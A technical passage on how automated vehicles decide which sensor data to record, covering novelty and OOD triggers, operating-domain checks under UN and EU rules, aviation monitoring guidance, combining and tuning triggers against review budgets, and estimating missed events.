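Reis and colleagues later built a general scheme around this idea. Sample-only triggers, which they call data-intrinsic, look only at the current window of data and return yes or no. Examples are a braking limit, a rule that fires when a detector counts more than five people, and shadow mode. Dataset-relative triggers, which they call dataset-specific, compare the window with a dataset and return a score.

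Reis and colleagues say that a frozen OOD score resembles a sample-only trigger in use, although it looks dataset-relative because developers fit it to training data. The Smart Black Box is a mixture, because its event values are fixed but whether it keeps a clip depends on what else is in the store.

They then describe recording as a feedback loop, like a thermostat. The software keeps an estimate of the dataset's current state and compares it with a target state that developers have set. At each step it does the following:

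1. It turns the incoming sample into features.
2. It estimates how much adding the sample would reduce the gap between the current state and the target.
3. It saves the sample if the benefit is large enough.
4. It updates the estimate, which changes the value of every later sample.

Suppose a store holds 1,000 clips, 50 of them recorded at night, and the target is 25% night clips. Saving a day clip would lower the share of night clips further, so the software saves only night clips. After it saves 267 of them, the share reaches 25% and the software stops favoring night clips.

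The researchers leave open what the target should contain. They suggest properties such as relevance, balance and diversity, and treat many near-identical samples as something to avoid. It is easy to set a target for the share of night clips, but impossible to set one for a condition no one has thought of. A loop with a diversity target might still save a window containing such a condition if the window's features lie far from everything in the store.

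The paper that sets out this scheme contains no experiment and leaves building the components and validating them in real driving to future work. As an example implementation, it cites Reis (2025). *A Feedback-Control Framework for Efficient Dataset Collection from In-Vehicle Data Streams* concludes from its results that software can actively control how a dataset forms. The novelty score implements part of the loop, since it updates its estimate after each saved image, but it has a fixed threshold and no target state.

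### When a condition becomes normal before anyone has seen it

An adaptive trigger, unlike a fixed one, may discard further examples of a condition for weeks before a reviewer decides that the condition is important. The novelty score counts an object as part of the normal data within milliseconds of the car saving it, but the clip may wait days or weeks for upload and review.

With the traffic-sign settings, a car can start discarding identical objects after very few sightings. If it has saved *M* objects and *m* of them were exactly alike, the next identical one can score at most about *M*/*m*, however strange the object is. This ignores covariance blending, which loosens the limit somewhat. At the lowest threshold in the test, 2,500, a car with 10,000 saved objects would discard the fifth identical sighting, and a car with fewer than 2,500 would discard the second. At the highest threshold,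 30,000, a car would discard the second until it had saved about 30,000 objects. Real sightings differ in distance, angle and light, so a car would save more of them before discarding one.

Four clips are rarely enough for developers. Even if a model handled all four correctly, it could plausibly fail on half of all such cases. The early clips may also be the worst, for instance four distant views of an overturned lorry. A clip can also be lost before upload, and then the fleet has no recording of the condition even though the car's statistics still count it as familiar.

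The novelty score's statistics change only when an object is saved, but the feedback loop's equation updates its estimate with every incoming sample, saved or not. The accompanying list of requirements, however, ties the update to the decision whether to save. Taken literally, the equation means a condition could become familiar without ever being recorded.

If a team waits for a reviewer before treating a clip as normal, a smeared camera could keep triggering useless recordings until the review, whereas an adaptive score would soon stop flagging the smear. A quota is a reasonable compromise. The car might save up to 50 similar clips, then only count the rest. A counter takes a few bytes, and a reviewer who sees that a car discarded 400 windows like a certain clip can ask for more like it to be saved.

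The running totals also let the software reverse a decision. If the car keeps the roughly 10-kilobyte vector of each saved object, the software can subtract it from the totals, and the next similar object will score as novel again.

Lindberg's filter limits the problem in another way. Its reference always includes the first 2,000 city images, plus a limited number of accepted images (1,000 in some versions). One version keeps the most recently accepted images, so a condition that hasn't appeared for a while drops out, and the filter can accept it again when it returns. The permanent city images stop the reference from drifting with gradual changes until night-time country roads look as ordinary as the original city streets.

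Fleet operators also have to choose whether cars share their statistics. If 1,000 cars keep separate statistics and each saves four examples of a condition, reviewers get 4,000 clips. If the cars pool their statistics after every sighting, reviewers might get only four, possibly all from the same street on the same morning. Lindberg tested pooling with four simulated clients that each received a different part of the data, and found the same patterns as with a single stream. Operators could pool the statistics only once a week, so that many cars record a new condition before any of them stops saving it.

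## Checks on the approved operating domain: road and aviation rules

A check on the operational design domain (ODD) compares current conditions with limits that the manufacturer declared for approval. Those limits stay the same until the approval changes, so the check can't adapt to treat an unusual condition as normal, as a self-updating filter can. Regulators already require some cars to run such checks and log certain results.

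### Turning a declared condition into a check

To turn a declared condition into a check, engineers need a source of current values for it, a limit, and an action for when the vehicle crosses the limit. The European Commission's (2021) draft rules for fully automated vehicles list weather conditions that could be checked this way: the shortest range of vision in fog, the heaviest rain and snowfall, the strongest wind, the lowest and highest brightness, and the temperatures that allow full speed. The final rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

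The table shows a few example checks for a system that drives on motorways. The rain limit is invented, and the other rows follow the UN regulation described below.

| Condition | Source of the value | Limit | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road type | Position and a stored map | Motorway-type road | Ask the driver to take over before the exit |
| Driver present | Seat and belt sensors | Out of the seat for over 1 second | Ask the driver to take over |
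| Rain | Windscreen sensor | 4 mm per hour | Ask the driver to take over |
| Forward visibility | Distance at which the sensors still detect vehicles | 60 metres at 80 km/h | Slow down |

A car can measure its position to within a few metres and its speed almost exactly, but it cannot measure visibility directly. The software has to infer visibility from what the sensors still detect, and on an empty road there is little to detect.

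### What UN Regulation No. 157 makes a car log

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes within its lane at up to 130 km/h without the driver's input. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the UN treaty register lists 57 parties to it.

The system may be active only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The driver must be belted and available, the system must have passed its self-check, and the weather and road must allow operation. If any of these conditions fails, the system must normally issue a transition demand at once, warning the driver to take over. The warning must escalate within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded after at least ten seconds, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre and brings itself to a stop.

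The regulation distinguishes planned from unplanned events. The end of the motorway is a planned event, so the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver does nothing. Unplanned events include road works, bad weather, emergency vehicles, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck. For these, the demand comes when the car detects them.

Poor visibility may only require the car to slow down. A car approved for 130 km/h must detect objects 150 metres ahead, while one approved for 80 km/h must detect them at only 60 metres. The software must lower the car's maximum speed when spray or fog shortens its detection range. A car that followed the same figures would slow to 80 km/h once its range had fallen to 60 metres.

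Every such car carries a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). It must log when the driving system switches on or off, each transition demand, emergency and minimum risk manoeuvres, detected collisions, severe failures, and a signal that the crash recorder has triggered. It also logs some lane-change events, several of them only if they occur within the 30 seconds before a more serious event.

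Each transition demand gets one of eight reasons. Five concern the driver, such as an unfastened belt or a press on the brake, and one is a system failure. The other two are "planned event" and "unplanned event".

Besides this flag and reason, the required entry holds the date, the time to within a second, and a way to identify the software version. It doesn't include camera images, lidar scans, speed, position or the rain reading. An entry for rain above the limit therefore looks the same as one for a load that fell off a truck. Without a position, an investigator can't look up the weather. Fog that only slows the car leaves no entry, since a reduced maximum speed isn't on the list.

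According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, the drafting group's main aim for the recorder was to monitor safety performance and show when the system was in control. The recorder was never meant to supply training data, and its small entries suit its purpose. A footnote in the regulation mentions a possible capacity of 2,500 timestamps for six months of use, or about 14 a day. At 20 bytes each, they would fill only 50 kilobytes.

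These are minimum requirements, and a manufacturer can also use the same events to save the ring buffer. The clip would have to be fairly long, because a car at 130 km/h that waits ten seconds for the driver and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared stops about 19 seconds after the demand. The regulation normally allows no harder braking than this in a minimum risk manoeuvre.

### A bus that saves sensor data on leaving automated mode

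*Introducing Flowride® Logger, an Onboard Data Collection Framework for Commercial Automated Vehicles*, by Par, Peker and colleagues, describes a recorder on an automated city bus in Stavanger, Norway. It saves 20 seconds before and 20 seconds after any intervention by the safety driver or an operator, any minimum risk manoeuvre, and any acceleration or jerk beyond a comfort limit.

The bus drives a 2.2 km route for six hours a day. Recording every selected signal would produce 73 megabytes per second, or about 1.6 terabytes a day, which the team considered impractical to transmit. At that rate, a 40-second clip takes up about 2.9 gigabytes, and the buffer needs around 1.5 gigabytes of memory to hold the 20 seconds before an event. A second logger runs throughout each trip and keeps the same processed data but a different selection of raw sensor data.

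Unlike the UN log, the bus records a front camera image and a thinned-out lidar scan of the scene that caused the event. Par and colleagues checked whether the recorder lost any messages and found no losses on the day they examined. They didn't report how many clips reviewers found useful, so the yield can't be compared with that of other triggers.

### The new UN rules on automated driving

Lane keeping on motorways is a narrow case. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that on June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for vehicles that drive themselves without a human fallback. The forum passed matching rules under two treaties because the United States, Canada and China haven't joined the older one, from 1958.

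As of October 2026, the regulation under the 1958 treaty was not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated July 30 provisionally numbers it 185 and gives the parties six months to object. The regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* puts the number of parties at 62, so 13 would have to object to block it. The same article quotes a UN official who expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

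The new rules explicitly include the ODD in logging. A guidance document listed by GlobalAutoRegs describes two kinds of record: a timestamped entry for events such as switching on, leaving the ODD, or falling back to a safe state, and data about the vehicle's motion and its sensors from the period around a triggering event such as a collision. On that description, an ODD exit without a collision would still produce only a timestamped entry.

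Camera images are the biggest change from Regulation No. 157. An April 2026 proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require recording them from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after. The drafters amended the recording specifications again before the June vote, so the figures in the adopted text may differ. They left near-misses to a second phase because the group first had to agree on what counts as a near-miss and what recording near-misses would add to safety.

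Otherwise, the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. The manufacturer therefore still has to decide which uneventful ODD exits to record in full.

### The TRL proposal: exits and near-exits

*Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Chapman, 2022), a report published by the transport research company TRL for the UK's Department for Transport, treats the approach to the boundary of the approved operating domain as an event in its own right. It recommends what low-speed automated vehicles should record. These are shuttles and similar vehicles that travel at no more than 20 miles per hour in towns.

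The proposal divides triggers into lagging and leading measures. Lagging measures fire when something has already gone wrong, such as a collision with a pedestrian, a minimum risk manoeuvre, a failed sensor or a door that opens in motion. Leading measures fire on signs that something could go wrong, such as a close pass or the early stage of emergency braking. In the terms used for the other triggers, lagging measures have a high yield but catch few of the events that matter, while leading measures catch more of them but also produce more false triggers.

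A confirmed exit from the ODD is a lagging measure, while a potential exit, in which the vehicle comes close to the boundary but may not have crossed it, is a leading one. If the rain limit is 4 mm per hour, a team might treat steady rain of 3.5 mm per hour as a potential exit.

Chapman keeps the ODD exit separate from the minimum risk manoeuvre that should follow it, so that investigators can measure the delay between them, which a single combined flag would hide. If rain passes the limit at 14:03:10 and the manoeuvre starts at 14:03:40, the vehicle has driven for 30 seconds outside its approved conditions.

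Chapman suggests a lagging threshold of 0.5 g and a leading threshold of 0.3 g for sudden changes in speed. Both are well below the threshold of ordinary crash recorders, which would miss a slow vehicle hitting a pedestrian. Steady braking from 20 miles per hour stops a shuttle in 1.8 seconds at 0.5 g and in 3 seconds at 0.3 g. A shuttle with standing passengers probably brakes more gently than a car in town, which would make the lower threshold more usable than it was in the Virginia Tech studies. Chapman recommends checking the thresholds against recordings of each vehicle's normal motion and keeping them adjustable.

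The report uses a hypothetical example to show how to judge a leading measure. If 10% of the measure's triggers are collisions, 60% are clear near-misses and 30% are false, it finds seven times as many useful cases as counting collisions alone. If 10% are collisions and the rest are false, it adds nothing. Reviewers therefore have to sample the clips before anyone relies on the trigger.

The proposed record for leading measures covers ten seconds on each side of the event. It includes speed, position and the state of the automated system, and a vehicle with proximity triggers would also record where nearby objects were. Each object gets one of four classes: static, vehicle, vulnerable road user or "moving unknown". A flock of birds would at best be a moving unknown. Such a record may be enough to work out why a shuttle stopped, but developers can't retrain a camera model on it.

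According to Chapman, Germany's road traffic law, as amended in 2021, requires data including weather and environmental conditions and geographical position to be stored when a supervisor intervenes or a conflict occurs. With these data, an analyst could tell a rainstorm from a fallen load more often than with the UN lane-keeping log. The law also covers near-accidents, but Chapman notes that it doesn't clearly define them.

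The TRL proposal describes itself as neither complete nor final, and it reports no trial of its thresholds. Its most useful part is the distinction between confirmed and potential exits, which a team could apply to any declared limit.

### Aviation: monitoring the domain throughout a flight

Chapman notes that regulators require aircraft, ships and trains to record key data throughout operation, and that airlines also use quick access recorders to collect routine flight data for safety analysis. An aircraft's speed and height are therefore available for every moment of a flight, whether or not a trigger fires. It is still unclear what to record about a learned model, whose camera images take up far more storage than flight data.

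The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers systems that assist a person or work alongside one in the second issue of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024). EASA asks applicants to define the ODD of each learned component and to build in monitors that check whether inputs stay inside it, in both range and distribution, and whether outputs stay within their expected performance and confidence. It also asks them to record the results of all these monitors and to identify what else they need to record to keep assessing safety in service.

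The range check resembles the road checks. A runway detector might be approved for a cone-shaped approach path, like the one Dario and colleagues studied. If the cone extended 4 degrees to either side (an invented figure), it would reach 210 metres from the centre line at a distance of 3 km. A position error of 5 metres would change the aircraft's measured angle by only about 0.1 degrees there, so a false crossing would happen only when the aircraft was already flying along the edge.

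Checking the distribution is harder. Suppose 5% of the training approaches took place at dusk and the airline then opens a route on which 60% do. Each approach passes every range check, but most approaches on the route take place in conditions that made up a small part of the training data. To detect this, the airline has to count dusk approaches over many flights or compute an OOD score for each input, though such scores have weaknesses. EASA's approach therefore covers more than a list of limits can, but its signal is harder to explain to a reviewer.

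### Rain near the limit

Weather measurements are much noisier than position measurements. Suppose a car's rain limit is 4 mm per hour, the true rate is 3 mm per hour, and the sensor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 mm per hour. A reading crosses the limit when it is more than 1 mm per hour too high, which happens 16% of the time. With one reading per ten-second window, the car saves about 57 clips an hour even though the rain is within the limit.

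The usual remedy is to require several readings in a row. If the errors are independent, three consecutive readings all exceed the limit with probability 0.16 × 0.16 × 0.16, or 0.4%. But the check then also misses more real crossings. The table compares three rules under the same assumption.

| Rule | False crossing when true rain is 3 | Missed crossing when true rain is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One reading above 4 | 16% | 16% |
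| Three readings in a row above 4 | 0.4% | 40% |
| Average of three readings above 4 | 4% | 4% |

For rain, the second rule is probably the best choice. A shower lasts for minutes, so the check gets several sets of readings. If it misses the rain 40% of the time on one set, it misses four sets in a row only about 3% of the time. For something brief, such as a patch of missing lane markings, the average would be safer.

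Errors in real readings aren't independent, though, because a film of dirt, a badly calibrated sensor or the airflow at a certain speed pushes every reading on a trip in the same direction. If half of the variance in the error comes from an offset that all three readings share, the chance of three false crossings in a row is 3.4%, more than eight times the figure for independent errors. If the whole error is a shared offset, the chance is 16%, the same as for a single reading.

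A second source, such as the wiper setting or a weather service, can remove an offset that all readings from one sensor share, as long as it doesn't fail for the same reason. Taking more readings from the same sensor can't. A team can also set a lower limit for returning to normal. If the car counts as outside the ODD above 4 mm of rain per hour and back inside only below 2, a long shower that hovers around 4 produces a few clips instead of dozens.

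### Novel scenes inside the limits, familiar scenes outside them

Checking operating limits does little to detect novelty, even when the measurements are perfect. A flock of birds on a dry motorway at noon crosses no limit on road type, weather, speed or light. Adding conditions to the list doesn't help much, because developers can only list what they have thought of. In the UN talks of May 2026, experts discussed whether to count animals as road users, and the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Under that approach, the system should handle a bird on the road as part of its domain, so the bird's appearance wouldn't count as an exit.

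Regulation No. 157 lists a load falling from a truck as a reason for a transition demand, but the car issues the demand only if it detects the load. If the detector doesn't recognise a runaway tyre, that failure causes problems for the model and also keeps the check from triggering.

Many crossings of the domain boundary, however, show nothing new. If each of the 1,000 cars in the hypothetical fleet ends its daily hour by leaving a motorway, the fleet issues 1,000 planned transition demands a day, compared with 36 novel windows. Software can skip the planned demands by their reason code, but it can't do the same for rain. A front passing over one city might push 200 cars across the limit in a morning and produce 200 clips of wet motorway.

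Those clips may not be new to the model either, since the approved domain needn't match the conditions covered by the training data. A team may have trained on images from outside the declared domain, like the runway images that Dario and colleagues dropped. The approval can also cover conditions that are rare in the training data, such as when it allows rain up to 4 mm per hour at night but the training set has hardly any wet nights.

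### Why the check is still worth running

An ODD check takes very little computation, since it compares a few numbers the vehicle already has. It needs no training data, and changing the camera doesn't affect it unless one of the values comes from the camera. A reviewer who opens a clip labelled "rain 4.6, limit 4.0" knows why the vehicle saved it and can check whether the label is right, which is rarely possible when the trigger is a distance between two feature vectors.

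The link to the approval matters more, because a car that keeps driving itself outside its declared conditions is a problem even if the scene is dull and the model makes no mistake. The manufacturer may have to explain it to a regulator, and a clip of ordinary wet motorway is the right evidence for that. The number of crossings is a weaker measure of safety, because the manufacturer proposes the limits and a more generous rain limit produces fewer crossings.

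Developers can also use the crossings to extend the domain. To raise the rain limit from 4 to 6 mm per hour, they need evidence of how the model performs between those rates, where it isn't allowed to drive. After a transition demand, the driver takes over and the model can keep running in shadow mode. If the car records for a few minutes after some of these handovers, developers can compare the model's outputs with the driver's actions on wet roads without the system driving outside its approval.

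## The triggers compared, combined and tuned

An ODD check alone misses a flock of birds on a dry motorway, and every other family of trigger also misses some unusual conditions. The table compares the families.

| Trigger | What sets it off | Typical false trigger | Typical miss | On-board cost | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion threshold | Braking, turning or another motion signal passes a limit | Late braking for an ordinary queue | Gentle slowing for a strange object | Almost none | Field counts from two large driving studies |
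| Comparison with the driver | A model in shadow mode chooses differently from the driver | A difference in driving style | An error that driver and model share | One driving model, if the car doesn't already run it | No rates from Tesla; a short road test without a capture rate |
| Cross-check | Two sensors or models disagree | A slightly misaligned sensor | An object that both miss | A second detector | Hand-checked samples from recorded drives |
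| Predictive uncertainty | A model is unsure, or several models differ | An ambiguous junction | A confident error | Several networks or several runs | Simulated failures; poor results on recorded drives |
| OOD score | Features lie far from the training data | A new camera | A new event in a familiar scene | One network run and stored statistics | Recorded datasets |
| Rarity score | The window differs from what is already stored | A faulty sensor | A condition that the store already counts as familiar | One network run and running totals | Simulation and recorded images |
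| ODD check | A measured condition crosses a declared limit | A noisy rain reading | A novel scene inside the limits | Almost none | Legal rules, but no published rates |

Triggers share a computer with the driving software, so the resources they use matter. *A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training* (2026), which filters recordings on the vehicle, has to meet limits on latency, memory and energy. A trigger needs less computation if it reuses work that the car already does. Karpathy's patent *SYSTEM AND METHOD FOR OBTAINING TRAINING DATA* applies a small classifier to an intermediate result of a network already processing the sensor data, and the classifier's score helps decide whether the car transmits the data.

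Even a separate large network needs little energy if it runs once per ten-second window. Pavuluri and colleagues' energy estimate for their video network works out to between 14 and 17 joules per clip, so the network would use at most 1.7 watt-hours in an hour of driving.

### Figures that cannot be compared

The published yields range from under 1% to 100%, but they are not a sound basis for ranking the triggers because they measure different things. Kang and colleagues' 98% for the camera and lidar rule counts errors by a weak detector. The 22% for hard braking in SHRP 2 counts traffic conflicts, whether or not the scene was novel.

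Yield also depends on how common the target is in the test data. On the benchmark where the prediction-error score reached an average precision of 0.29, 24% of the clips were worth reviewing, so the score did 1.2 times as well as chance. A perfect score would have done only about four times as well as chance. The 100-Car braking rule had a yield of 32% when about one window in 1,700 held a valid event, so it did about 500 times as well as chance. But reviewers in that study recognised conflicts largely by the driver's evasive manoeuvre, which is often hard braking, the same behaviour the rule detects.

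The review *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025) calls for standard definitions of corner cases, the rare and difficult situations that automated cars have to handle, so that researchers can compare results. It also criticises studies of rare events that report only accuracy. In the invented fleet, a trigger that never fired would classify 99.99% of windows correctly.

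A team can avoid these problems by running all its candidate triggers on the same continuous recordings and checking them against one set of labels.

### Setting the threshold from a review budget

Reviewers' time is usually easier to estimate than the value of a clip, so it makes a good starting point. Suppose the reviewers of the invented fleet can watch 360 clips a day, which at 30 seconds each is three hours of video. The fleet produces 360,000 windows a day, of which 36 are novel. The saved clips must fit the budget:

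*f* × 359,964 + *c* × 36 ≤ 360

The false-trigger rate *f* can be at most 0.091% when the capture rate *c* is 90%, and 0.1% when it is zero. The limit is therefore about 0.1% at any capture rate, or one false clip per car for every 2.8 hours of driving. At its limit, a trigger with 90% capture would have a yield of 9%.

The team then sets the threshold at the score that one window in 1,000 exceeds in ordinary driving data it didn't use to build the trigger. In 10,000 windows, or 28 hours of driving, about ten scores lie above that value, and the true rate could easily be a third higher or lower. In 278 hours, about 100 scores do, and the error falls to around 10%.

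The 100-Car braking rule has a false-trigger rate of about 0.05%, which would use half of this budget. The forward time-to-collision rule, at 0.16%, would exceed the budget on its own.

Signals designed for another purpose can miss the budget by much more. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) tests a check meant to stop an automated car from committing to a manoeuvre when another road user's intentions may conflict with it. In 5.86 minutes of ordinary driving, the original version fired nine times and the revised version twice. The revised rate of 0.341 per minute was within the bound the researchers had set beforehand. If the invented fleet used the check as a recording trigger, it would save about 20,000 clips a day, 57 times the budget. The sample is very small, but any rate near this one would be far too high for a recorder.

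All nine false triggers happened because the software labelled a routine pass as uncertain, scored it as half a conflict, and added up these half-conflicts over time until they passed the limit. The researchers reduced the false triggers by changing how the check handled uncertain cases. Raising the limit would have removed them too, but it would also have missed real conflicts with the same score. It is therefore worth reviewing a batch of false clips before changing the limit.

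All the triggers share one budget. If seven triggers each fire falsely on 0.1% of windows and rarely on the same ones, reviewers get about 2,500 clips a day. An even split of the budget would give each trigger about 50 clips, but it is better to split it by how many more useful clips each trigger would add if its limit were loosened. Suppose ten more clips a day from the braking trigger would include two useful ones, and ten more from the OOD trigger would include half of one on average. The team should then move clips from the OOD trigger to the braking trigger until the two gains are equal. It should count only events that no other trigger caught, or it will use two clips on the same event.

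### When a miss costs more than a false trigger

A budget fixes the number of clips without asking whether it is the right number. For that, a team has to compare the cost of a miss with the cost of a false trigger. Let *P* be the probability that a window is novel, given its score, and let a miss cost *r* times as much as a false trigger. Discarding the window costs *P* × *r* on average, and saving it costs 1 − *P*. Saving is cheaper when

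*P* > 1 / (1 + *r*)

If missing a novel window is 100 times as bad as saving an ordinary one, the car should save any window with at least a 1% chance of being novel. Only one window in 10,000 is novel, so a window reaches 1% only when its score is about 100 times as likely among novel windows as among ordinary ones.

To see how this affects a threshold, suppose the scores of ordinary windows are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of novel windows have the same distribution but with mean 3. A score *s* is then e^(3*s* − 4.5) times as likely for a novel window as for an ordinary one.

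| Cost of a miss, in false triggers | Threshold | Capture rate | Novel clips per day | Ordinary clips per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.80 | 21% | 8 | 26 |
| 100 | 3.04 | 49% | 17 | 430 |
| 1,000 | 2.27 | 77% | 28 | 4,200 |

With a budget of 360 clips, the threshold is about 3.10. A team that accepts this budget is in effect treating a missed novel window as about 80 times as bad as a pointless clip. If its engineers think the ratio is nearer 1,000, they have an argument for hiring more reviewers.

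The example is optimistic because it assumes a score with an AUC of 0.98. Ranjbar and colleagues' score reached an AUC of 0.80 on night images. If the scores followed bell curves with that AUC, a trigger with the same 0.1% false-trigger rate would capture about 3% of the novel windows, or one a day.

Missing an example matters more for some conditions than for others. If a condition turns up somewhere in the fleet every day, another example will come tomorrow, but if it turns up twice a year, a miss may delay the developers by six months. An easy way to account for this is to give triggers different upload priorities as well as different thresholds. Niu and Gaikaiwari (2024), in *Systems and techniques for prioritizing collection and offload of autonomous vehicle data*, a patent assigned to the robotaxi company GM Cruise, describe cars that receive triggers from a central fleet system and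 transmit the resulting data according to the priorities attached to them. If the priority is high enough, the car stops driving to process and send the data. A patent isn't evidence that anyone's cars work this way, but stopping makes sense for a robotaxi that has just recorded a serious failure.

### Any trigger, or two that agree

A car with several triggers needs a rule for combining them. It can save a window when any trigger fires, as Reis and colleagues' prototype does with an OR gate, or only when two fire together. Suppose two triggers with independent results each capture 60% of the novel windows and fire on 0.1% of the ordinary ones.

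| Rule | Capture rate | False-trigger rate | Novel clips per day | Ordinary clips per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger alone | 60% | 0.1% | 22 | 360 |
| Either fires | 84% | 0.2% | 30 | 720 |
| Both must fire | 36% | 0.0001% | 13 | 0.4 |

False triggers usually have shared causes, so requiring two triggers to agree doesn't remove almost all of them, as it would if they were independent. For example, a smeared camera raises an OOD score and an ensemble's uncertainty in the same windows. If the false triggers have a correlation of 0.2, both triggers fire on about 0.02% of ordinary windows, 200 times the rate in the table, and the number of ordinary clips rises from one every two or three days to 72 a day.

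The table also puts the agreement rule at a disadvantage, because that rule produces far fewer clips and a team using it could loosen both thresholds. The next table compares the rules at the same total false-trigger rate of 0.1%, for two weaker scores whose novel windows centre on 2 instead of 3. The correlation applies to both novel and ordinary windows.

| Correlation between the two triggers | Capture rate if either fires | Capture rate if both must fire |
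|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 12% |

Requiring the triggers to agree is clearly better when they are independent, but a modest correlation between them is enough to reverse the result. A team should therefore measure how often its triggers fire together on ordinary driving before it chooses, which requires no labels for novel windows.

Requiring two triggers to agree also works only if both can detect the same events. Sudweeks's figures for the 100-Car data show that either hard braking or a short forward time-to-collision flagged 74.7% of the valid events, and both flagged 24.2%. Requiring both would have missed about two thirds of the events that at least one flagged. The loss would probably be greater with a camera score and a braking limit, because a strange object that doesn't make the driver brake sets off only the camera score.

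It therefore makes sense to join triggers from different families with OR, and to use AND to remove a known cause of false triggers from a single trigger. For example, an OOD trigger might save a window only if the score is high and the camera's own dirt check is clear. This condition will miss the occasional novel scene that a car meets with a dirty lens.

### Cascades and limits for each car

A cascade is an agreement rule in which the later trigger runs only on the windows that the earlier one flagged. The order doesn't change which windows the car saves, but it changes how much computing the car needs. Suppose a first stage that needs little computing captures 95% of the novel windows and passes 5% of the ordinary ones, and a larger network then keeps 80% of the novel windows it receives and 2% of the ordinary ones. If the stages' errors are independent, the cascade captures 76% of the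 novel windows and has a false-trigger rate of 0.1%. The large network runs about 18 times per hour of driving instead of 360. It has to finish before the ring buffer overwrites the window, but a 30-second buffer leaves plenty of time.

Keeping only 2% of the ordinary windows is hard. Sudweeks's classifier for sudden steering kept 58% of them. With the same loose first stage, it would have left a false-trigger rate of 2.9%, or more than 10,000 clips a day.

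A cascade cannot stop a faulty car from saving too many clips. A budget of 360 clips a day for 1,000 cars allows each car about one clip every three days on average. Ten cars with smeared cameras could save 3,600 clips in their daily hour of driving, leaving reviewers little time for anything else. A cap of five clips per car per day would limit those ten cars to 50. A healthy car would almost never exceed the cap through chance false triggers, since six independent ones in a day would happen about twice in a million car-days.

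Real events come in clumps, however, so a car that drives into a flooded town could use up its five clips in the first minute. The software can reduce this problem by counting consecutive windows as one clip and by giving each trigger its own cap, so that a run of OOD alarms doesn't block a recording of a collision.

### A hybrid set, and triggers written by language models

*IDA Intelligent Data Recording for Automated Driving*, by Wurst, Botsch and Utschick, proposes a recorder that combines hand-written rules with learned triggers. The rules cover critical distances, violent motion, differences between the driver and the automated system, disagreement between sensors, and categories such as weather and light. The learned part clusters recorded scenarios and looks for outliers. It can catch scenarios that nobody has described in a rule, while the rules give reviewers a reason they can check,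 which a learned score doesn't.

For violent motion, Wurst and colleagues took limits of 0.6 g for braking and 0.7 g for sideways acceleration from the 100-Car study. For critical distances, they project each vehicle's path from its current position, speed and acceleration. This can trigger recording earlier than a time-to-collision based on speed alone. For example, two cars are travelling 20 metres apart, both at 20 metres per second, when the one in front starts to brake at 4 metres per second squared. The gap isn't closing at that instant, so the speed-based time-to-collision is infinite, but the projection predicts a collision after 3.2 seconds. The projection also causes more false triggers, because most drivers in front brake only briefly. Wurst and colleagues report no error rates for the combined recorder, so their concept supports the choice of triggers but not any particular way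 of combining them.

The rule-based part of such a set needs constant maintenance, since developers keep thinking of new conditions. In April 2026, Reis and colleagues published a prototype that uses a language model to write the triggers. A person types a request, such as "Find me pedestrians when its snowy", and the model receives it along with a formal grammar and documents about the vehicle's signals. The model returns a structured description of the trigger, which joins simple tests with AND and NOT. In this case the tests would be that a detector finds a person and that an image classifier recognises snow. Software in the car reads the description and runs prewritten code for each test. The car runs neither the language model nor any code the model generated.

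Reis and colleagues compared this with two alternatives, using 14 requests and 35 hand-labelled images. In one, the same model wrote ordinary program code for the trigger. In the other, a vision-language model, which takes images and text together, gave a yes-or-no answer for each image.

| Method | Share of matching images found | Similarity of two versions of the same trigger | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
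| Restricted trigger language | 0.66 | 0.97 | Lowest |
| Ordinary program code | 0.76 | 0.39 | Higher, often because of redundant checks |
| Vision-language model | 0.75 | Not applicable | Highest |

The similarity column shows how closely the model's triggers matched when it answered the same request twice, with 1 meaning identical text. A measure of meaning instead of text gave a smaller gap, 0.92 against 0.80. Consistency matters because a team that rewrites a trigger after a software update wants the new clips to be comparable with the old ones.

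The restricted language missed about a third of the matching images. Joining tests with AND makes such misses likely. If the detector finds 85% of pedestrians and the classifier recognises 80% of snowy scenes, the combined trigger captures at most 68% if their errors are independent. Reis and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to the detector and classifier, which the trigger language can't correct. The test is also too small to show whether false triggers are rare enough for a fleet. A trigger that fires falsely on 1% of ordinary windows would probably produce no false triggers in a test of 35 images.

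The vision-language model had the best overall balance of yield and capture, with an F1 score of 0.67, but it needs a separate run for every trigger. As the second stage of a cascade, it would run only on the few windows that a faster trigger flagged, so its slowness would matter much less.

### Estimating misses from the overlap between triggers

Two triggers that look for the same events can also help a team to estimate how many events both missed. Ecologists count fish this way. They catch some, mark them, release them and fish again. If half of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about half of the population. In general, if one trigger captures *n*₁ events, the other *n*₂, and both capture *m*, the estimated total is

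*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Epidemiologists apply the method to overlapping disease registers. For small samples, *Hepatitis A surveillance* adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result. Suppose reviewers of the invented fleet confirm 20 novel windows from one trigger and 18 from another, with 12 windows in both sets. The corrected estimate of the total is 21 × 19 / 13 − 1, or about 30. The triggers found 26 different windows between them, so they probably missed about four. The 95% interval for the total is 24 to 35, so they could have missed none or as many as nine.

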